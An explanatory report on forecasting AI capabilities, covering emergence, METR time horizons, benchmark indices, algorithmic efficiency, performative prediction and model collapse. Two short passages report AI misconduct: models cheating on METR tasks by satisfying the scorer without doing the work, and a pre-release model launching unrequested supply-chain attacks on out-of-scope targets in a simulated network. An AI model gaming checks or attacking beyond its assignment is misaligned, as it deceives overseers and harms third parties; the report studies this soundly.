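Some abilities appear suddenly while a single model is training. The best-known case involves induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use for the next prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, the model predicts "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". An induction head depends on a simpler head that records, at each position, which token came just before.

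Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested Pythia models on random sequences that repeat. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the repetition lowered the models' loss by only about 0.02. At the next public checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, it lowered their loss by 9.7. Models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters all made this jump between the same two checkpoints.

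This is why a jump over training steps is not a jump over scale. A chart of any one of these models during training has a cliff in it. A chart of ability against model size has no matching cliff, because all three sizes learned to copy at the same point, although the smallest later lost some of the ability. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates $U$ before induction heads form:

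$$U = e^{13.54}\,B^{-0.470}\,C^{-0.589}$$

$B$ is the number of text sequences per update, and $C$ is the number of tokens in each. The formula does not include the number of parameters. Doubling the sequence length cuts the number of updates by about a third.

A jump during training appears as a jump across model sizes only when models of different sizes make it at different times and training stops between those times. Suppose a small model would learn a task after 200,000 steps and a larger one after 100,000. If both stop at 143,000 steps, as Pythia's runs did, only the larger model will have learned the task, though the small one would have learned it with more training. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned their tasks earlier on average.

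In their runs, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two checkpoints, as several heads acquired the attention patterns that the task requires. To test whether these patterns caused the rise, they copied them from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and most of the missing ability appeared. This intervention is better evidence for a real change inside the model than the shape of any curve, but the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the rise could still have taken several hundred steps.

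Grokking is a delayed jump that comes after a model has memorised its training examples. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes the original experiments by Power and colleagues, in which small networks learned clock-face arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon had almost no loss on their training sums but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they suddenly got the new ones right too. In 466 such runs, Howe found that changes to the training procedure could shift the timing of the jump by a factor of about 100.

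Language models usually finish pretraining before they fit their training text closely, so grokking is unlikely to happen to a whole model. But Du and colleagues suggest that a model may fit some narrow pattern, such as addition, long before it fits the rest of the text.

Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They report that its output changed from fragments to proper words at a distinct point early in training, and that the loss curve did not show this change. They argue that the objection about metrics doesn't apply because their statistics are continuous. Yet a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so steady improvement in single letters could explain part of the change. They also tested only one model size, so their experiment can't show any effect of scale.

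### How far ahead a warning can come

Snell and colleagues tried to find where an ability would appear by using models that did not yet have it. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in their prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved that point further towards weaker models. Snell and colleagues described the score as flat down to some loss $E$ and rising in a straight line below it. They then fitted the position of the bend to the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

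$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Setting $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion parameters and checked it on the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions. They then used less and less of the data to find the earliest checkpoints that still gave a successful forecast. The forecasts worked 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on school mathematics, 2.3 times on a grammar-judgment test and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

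A forecast counted as successful if it fell within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 from that of a $10^{22}$ FLOP run, with compute divided well between model size and training data, takes about eight times the compute. That is more than the longest lead. Many of the actual errors were much smaller. The larger models also already existed, so the forecasts were predictions of held-out data, and Snell and colleagues had compared the formula with alternatives on the same four tasks.

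Snell and colleagues made one forecast that they could not check, because it was about a model that did not exist. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. Even the version with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16%. The researchers predicted that if Meta trained larger versions on the same text, the models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

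Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for tiny success rates in small models. A model answers the same question again and again, up to 100,000 times, until it has been right once or twice. Dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts gives an estimate of its success rate, which can be as low as one in 100,000. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, the success rate should follow

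$$P(N) = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

This formula has the same form as OpenAI's for GPT-4, with model size in place of compute. Hu and colleagues fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the scores of models with 2.4 billion. They used one series trained on program code and another on a mixture of code and ordinary text.

| Task | Predicted score | Actual score | Relative error |
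|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates, mixed series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Guessing films from emoji, mixed series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the first of these errors. All four predictions extended to only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used in the fit, or about 2.6 times its compute, and the best score was only 6%. The predictions show that progress below the usual limit of detection can be regular, but they did not forecast an ability becoming useful.

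On five of eight further tasks, in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from its prompt, success rates grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues showed that a need for several steps of reasoning can't explain the acceleration, because in their mathematical model it would slow growth. They suggest that a second mechanism takes over in larger models, but their only evidence is that a curve with two mechanisms fits better. Repeated sampling also requires an automatic way to check answers, and it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guesses are often right.

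Neither method appears to have had a published test on later, larger models.

Howe's third approach was to watch for the simpler head that induction heads depend on. In 30 runs of a two-layer model that differed only in their seeds, the model learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. Watching for the simpler head gave a median of 975 steps' warning, compared with 50 for the best rule based on training loss. Howe then preregistered the rule based on the simpler head and tested it on new runs. The jump came within the predicted 300-step range in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

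Howe next designed a language in which the simpler head is useful for another reason. In this test, the warning went off in all ten runs of models that could never learn to copy. Requiring a second signal as well removed these false alarms. Howe is the only author and the models are tiny, but few other forecasts of emergence have been tested this strictly. The rule gives no warning before training starts, and it works only for an ability whose internal mechanism someone already understands.

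### Checking a report of a jump

The checks below apply to any report that an ability has appeared suddenly. A reader should first find out whether the model could have memorised the test answers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that claims of emergence assume this did not happen, and that nobody has conclusively verified the assumption. The percentages in the table are upper limits at the 95% confidence level.

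| Check | Question to ask | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Does the probability of the right answer also stay at guessing level and then rise? | Only accuracy or exact match jumped |
| Sample size | How low a success rate could the test have detected in the smaller models? | Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3% |
| Seeds | How many training runs were there at each size? | One failed run is compatible with a 95% chance of success at that size, and ten failed runs with 26% |
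| Elicitation | Did anyone fine-tune the smaller models, or give them examples and room to reason? | The smaller models had only a plain prompt |
| Forecast | Did anyone publish a forecast before the larger model was trained? | Nobody tried to predict the score, so nobody knows whether it was predictable |

PaLM succeeded at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. This result does fairly well on the last check, because GPT-3's developers had suggested in print that their model had failed at the task for some reason other than its size. It does worse on the other checks, because the evidence is a right-or-wrong score from one training run per size, and none of the smaller models had been fine-tuned for the task.

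## Trends in capability over calendar time

Many of the best-known charts of AI progress plot performance against model release dates. The trends they show combine the effects of growth in compute, better algorithms, better data and the money that pays for all of them, whereas a scaling law relates performance to inputs such as compute and data.

Suppose a score rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in compute. If each year developers use four times as much compute and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective, the score rises by 10.8 points a year. If a shortage of chips then stops compute from growing, the trend drops to 4.8 points a year, although the scaling law has not changed.

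A trend can also continue while its cause changes. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its main models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but was much lower in later models. Between those two releases, OpenAI's models went from completing programming tasks that take a person four minutes to completing ones that take about six hours. On thezvi's reading, nearly all of that progress came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The small difference in loss may be partly a measurement artefact, since OpenAI had little held-out text and changed how its models split text into tokens.

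Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in models that anyone can download. Models straight out of pretraining already scored close to the best for their compute on a test of knowledge, but far below the best in mathematics.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The six-hour figure is based on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

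METR first finds out how long people take. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. A model with suitable tools then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

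On METR's first set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a shallow curve, with a $\beta$ of about 0.58, which implies a 43% chance of success on an eight-hour task. The curve also implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure isn't credible. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would ruin the estimate.

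People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires to do the tasks start without knowing the project, as a new employee would, so someone familiar with it would often need less time.

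The table gives some of METR's estimates. All but the last come from its January 2026 revision.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
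| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |

### Testing the doubling times

In that revision, METR (2026) fitted doubling times of 196.5 days to the whole series since 2019, 131 days to the models since 2023 and 89 days to those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes, the three doubling times imply horizons of about 200, 375 and 900 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured 719 minutes.

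The fastest trend came closest, but this is a weaker test than it looks because METR fitted the 89-day figure to models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The fit therefore already included data from most of the year it is supposed to predict. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and only the 719-minute figure includes that correction, not the 60-minute one.

The confidence interval is a bigger problem because it is too wide to distinguish between the two faster trends. Its lower end, five hours, is above the 200 minutes that the slowest trend implies, so the measurement counts against that trend. If the starting value of 60 minutes is right, the interval allows any doubling time from 57 to 149 days over that year. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean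 it."

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, its time-horizon estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the mix of tasks changed.

METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, when it published an update with much longer ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a human working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. The two figures fit the earlier series well. From 12 hours in February, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 45 hours by early September, when OpenAI began to release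 Astra. The new doubling time, about 110 days, is between the 89 and 131 days of the earlier trends.

A recorded forecast that turned out too low is a rarer kind of evidence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's time horizon when it does not write out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September, their rough estimate for Astra was 15 to 40 minutes. That figure is imprecise because the model had nearly saturated their tests, but even the low end of their wider range, eight minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

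### One index for many benchmarks

Time horizons cover mostly software work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows another logistic curve:

$$S_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all three together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link those tests.

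On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an $\alpha_b$ of 0.1, models with capabilities of 135, 150, 165 and 180 would score 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. Each step in capability is the same size, but the last adds only 13 points because scores are approaching 100%. The index can keep rising steadily as benchmarks saturate only if people keep writing harder ones.

On Epoch's scale, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, the annual gain implies that the horizon doubles about every four months, close to METR's own figure.

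A single company's models can improve faster than the frontier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data, including data on unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its finding that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. Naam objects that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

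### Whether one number can stand for many abilities

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this idea to language models. A model's score on a mathematics benchmark matters as evidence that the model can do mathematics, but memorised answers or errors in the answer key can make the score a poor measure of that ability.

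Combining many benchmarks cancels some of these errors but introduces another. Kearns found that a single general factor extracted from a table of scores is often little more than a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so everything appears to depend on one ability. He fitted a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. It predicted results on held-out benchmarks better than a method that extracts abilities without allowing for measurement error. Kearns did not test the ECI, but it also reduces a table of scores to one number per model, so two models with the same ECI may be good at different things.

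Time horizons have the same difficulty within software. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score every task in METR's original suite, that no task involves working with anyone else, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. METR reports that its agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. It finds that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from very different levels.

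The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from real work give a mixed answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026 the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve drawn through each month's pair of figures gives these horizons:

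| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

These estimates are rough, especially the 80% values, which lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but it is a small fraction of the working week that METR reports. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes and Google's at nine, and concludes that forecasts built on benchmarks badly overstate progress. He has a good case for work that has to be reliable. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, had already complained that 50% is a low bar. The 50% and 80% trends run in parallel on METR's tasks, so someone relying on the benchmark would not have expected them to diverge in real work.

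Some of the difference in level may come from how people estimate the time a task takes. METR's estimates are for newcomers to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

### Long tasks, cheating and harnesses

Locating the midpoint of a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and early in 2026 models began to fail too few of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and for 26 of those the human time was an estimate. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a few long tasks, together with the assumed shape of the curve, largely determine a strong model's time horizon.

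Cheating makes time-horizon estimates even less certain. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, and reviewers then have to decide how to score the attempt. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent rates METR has measured.

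Results also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI began releasing the model, and published the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models, but the higher one is closer to what a customer could get with the right software.

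### Whether the rise on ARC-AGI-3 was emergence

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 looks more like an ability arriving suddenly than any other recent result does. When the benchmark launched in March, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September.

These three scores don't meet the definition of emergence used so far, which compares smaller models with larger ones trained in the same way. The scores come from two companies, whose models differ in training method and data as well as size, so plotting them by date cannot show that scale was responsible for the change.

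The sudden rise in scores may reflect steady underlying improvement. When a model moves steadily along a logistic curve, the log-odds of its score $S$, $\ln[S/(1-S)]$, rise in a straight line. On ARC-AGI-3 they rose by about 4.5 in the four months to July and by about 1.4 in the next six weeks, or roughly one unit a month in both periods. These scores are roughly consistent with steady improvement, but three points are too few to establish it. In March, an analyst had only a score near zero and could not have worked out the rate from it. A regulator watching the benchmark would have had little warning whether the underlying improvement was steady or sudden.

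### Cyber capabilities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks cyber capability, where the dangers are more direct. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that results on its own cyber tasks had risen above their earlier trend. It also calculated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. A program can usually check whether a cyberattack worked, which makes cyber tasks well suited to both this kind of measurement and reinforcement learning. Progress may therefore be faster in cyber than in fields where success is harder to check.

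The news site The Next Web reported one of AISI's later results in September. AISI had run a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Without being asked, the model carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach a victim through software the victim relies on. The increase could come from greater skill at completing these attacks or a greater tendency to attempt them, so it doesn't measure capability alone.

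### Algorithmic efficiency

Part of any trend in capability over time comes from gains in algorithmic efficiency rather than bigger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If last year's best model took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train and a new one matches it with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, efficiency has risen fourfold.

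Researchers rarely observe algorithmic progress directly for leading models. They estimate how much capability grew, subtract the part due to extra compute, and call the rest algorithmic progress. That remainder also includes the effects of better data, training on the outputs of stronger models, any tuning to the benchmarks, and any error in the compute estimate.

The cleanest measurements track how long it takes to reach a target fixed in advance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set performance level as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82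 steps. This 33-fold speedup took roughly two years, and some of it comes from making fuller use of the same chips.

For AI in general, estimates of the annual gain range from about 3 to about 10 times. Compounded over seven years, that is a gain of between about 2,200 and ten million times. Cunningham and colleagues list the rate inside the leading companies among the biggest unknowns in the subject.

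Part of the disagreement may be about scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the gain from an improvement can depend on how much compute the developer uses. Suppose an old recipe's loss above the minimum falls as compute to the power −0.05 and a new one's as compute to the power −0.06. If the two are equally good at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the new recipe's advantage grows as compute rises above that level.

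| Compute with the old recipe (FLOP) | Compute the new recipe needs for the same loss | Apparent gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | $10^{18}$ | none |
| $10^{21}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 3.2 times |
| $10^{24}$ | $10^{23}$ | 10 times |

If a training recipe helps more at larger scales, a test at GPT-2's scale would miss most of its benefit. A company that adopted the recipe once and then kept enlarging its training runs would record algorithmic progress every year without discovering anything new. That progress would stop if the company's compute stopped growing.

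## Feedback from deployed models: changed data and user approval

One model can influence the training of the next through web text written by chatbots, clicks on search results and users' ratings. Each may create a feedback loop, even if AI does none of the research on its own successors.

A model creates such a loop only if it changes what people do or publish, the change enters the training data, and training on those data changes the next model in a way that keeps the process going. Most studies measure only one of these steps.

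### Predictions that change their own target

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority changes what people do, which makes the forecast wrong. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes this argument and a reply that three economists made in 1954. They replied that at least one forecast would come true if published, provided that the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast and both stay within fixed limits.

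*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and called predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two opposite examples from hospitals. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the patient may die as a result. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, and the hospital arranges extra care, the patient may stay well, and the model then looks inaccurate because the hospital used its prediction to help the patient.

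Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replaced this with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Write $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on the data that model $\phi$ brings about. A model $\theta_S$ is stable if

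$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_S))$$

No other model does better on the data that results from deploying $\theta_S$. A company that retrains a stable model on the latest data gets the same model back.

Whether retraining ever reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\epsilon$ is the furthest that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ describes how steeply the loss rises around its lowest point, and $\beta$ is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

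$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$.

Suppose a property website publishes one predicted price, $\theta$, and sellers partly follow it, so that the true average price becomes $1 + e\theta$. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average, so each retraining sets the new prediction to 1 plus $e$ times the old one. The curvature and $\beta$ are equal here, so the condition is that $e$ lies between −1 and 1.

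| Retraining round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, $e = 0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Prediction, $e = -0.5$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Prediction, $e = 1.2$ | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 | 25.96 |

With $e = 0.5$, retraining settles at 2, because a prediction of 2 produces an average of 2. A negative $e$ describes people who react against the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who all take the route that an app predicts to be fastest, and so block it. When $e$ is negative, successive predictions alternate between too high and too low, but they still settle if the reaction is weak enough. With $e = 1.2$, the predictions grow without limit. The self-consistent prediction is then −5, but retraining moves away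 from it.

At the stable point of 2, the website's predictions have no systematic error. Without the website the average price would be 1, so half of the average predicted price is the website's own effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish learning from steering. A platform can lower its loss by getting better at predicting what people do (learning) or by getting people to do what it can easily predict (steering), and the loss alone doesn't show which happened.

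The theorem can't establish whether a chatbot's feedback loop will settle. It requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which large neural networks don't have, and it assumes that a given model always leads to the same data, whatever people saw before. The guarantee fails if any one of its conditions isn't met.

### A field experiment on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how strongly a ranking changes people's behaviour. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results before they saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. Over five months the extension recorded about 57,000 searches. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the page had advertisements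 or shopping boxes above the results, clicks fell by 66%.

The order was random, so differences in result quality can't explain the drop. The sample of people was small, and the estimate for Bing, where the effect looked larger, is less precise. But the study measured a causal effect on ordinary people doing their usual searches, which few other studies of feedback have done.

The experiment measures only how ranking affects clicks. If a search company trains its ranking program on clicks, a result that slips one place might lose clicks, look less relevant and slip again, although researchers have developed ways to correct click data for position that might prevent this. To find out, the company could train one program on clicks from its usual order and another on clicks from shuffled results, then retrain each for several rounds on the clicks its own rankings receive. The feedback loop is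 closed if early, accidental differences in rank persist or grow under the first program and fade under the second.

The company's existing records would probably not be enough. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain why using the example of a lender that predicts who will default. Applicants with a high predicted risk pay more interest, which makes default more likely. If the lender's model always gives the same prediction to applicants with the same characteristics, the lender can't use its records to separate the effect of the characteristics from the effect of the prediction. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this, provided that the lender also records them. In the paper's simplest model, the extra error when the lender switches to a new predictor grows roughly as the square of the strength of the prediction's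 effect on default, so an effect twice as strong adds about four times as much error.

### Training on the output of earlier models

A language model's output can also become training text for later models. When this makes successive models worse, researchers call it model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model first loses information about rare cases and later converges on a distribution with little variety and little resemblance to the original.

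The mechanism needs no neural network. Start with a normal distribution, draw 100 numbers from it, and fit a new normal distribution to them by calculating their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Draw the next 100 numbers from the fitted distribution and repeat. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so each fit underestimates the variance, on average by one part in 100. After $n$ rounds the expected variance is

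$$\mathrm{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)^{n}\sigma_0^2$$

After 100 rounds this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37% of the original variance.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the expected variance at its original value in every round, but the distribution still collapses because sampling errors multiply from round to round. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. The average stays up only because the variance becomes very large in a few sequences of fits. In the median sequence, about 36% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds, compared with about 13% without the correction. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, even with the correction, the variance goes to zero with probability one.

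Rare items disappear in a similar way. If one text in 2,000 mentions a certain village, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 61% chance of not mentioning it. A model that learned this sample perfectly would never mention the village, so the village would be missing from every later sample too.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. They then used the model to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m on it, and repeated the process. When later generations trained on no real articles, they reported a loss of 20 to 28 perplexity points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the degradation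 was minor. Later generations produced more text to which the first model had assigned the highest probability, but also more bizarre text that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about translation into more than 100 languages.

This experiment shows how training on model output affects a small model under harsh conditions. Each generation trained mostly or entirely on the previous generation's output, and the researchers did not filter out bad text. They also generated the text with beam search, which favours the most probable continuations and so probably removes variety faster than ordinary sampling does.

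### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new web pages don't replace old ones. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. The loss on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new collection replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier data.

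Later models in the second group had more training text, which might have explained their success. The researchers checked this by training another sequence of models on equally large datasets of only synthetic text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the retained stories must have helped.

They also analysed linear models, in which the error is easy to follow. With accumulation, the tenth model's data consist of ten batches of equal size, and the newest is a tenth of the total. Its random errors therefore move the fit only a tenth as far, and contribute a hundredth as much to the squared error. In general, round $i$ adds $1/i^2$, and the total approaches a limit:

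$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The table gives each model's approximate error as a multiple of the first model's, which learned from real data alone. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds 1 to this multiple. If the data are purely synthetic but the batches grow, round $i$ adds about $1/i$, and the total increases without limit.

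| Data for each new model | 10th model | 100th model | 1,000th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Synthetic only, with growing batches | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Real data and all synthetic batches | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Even when the error stays bounded, it can end up higher than with real data alone, by 64% in the last row. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating synthetic data can produce a worse final model than training only on real data. Image models trained on photographs of faces also kept getting worse under accumulation, although much more slowly than under replacement. They still varied the main features of a face but no longer produced details such as glasses.

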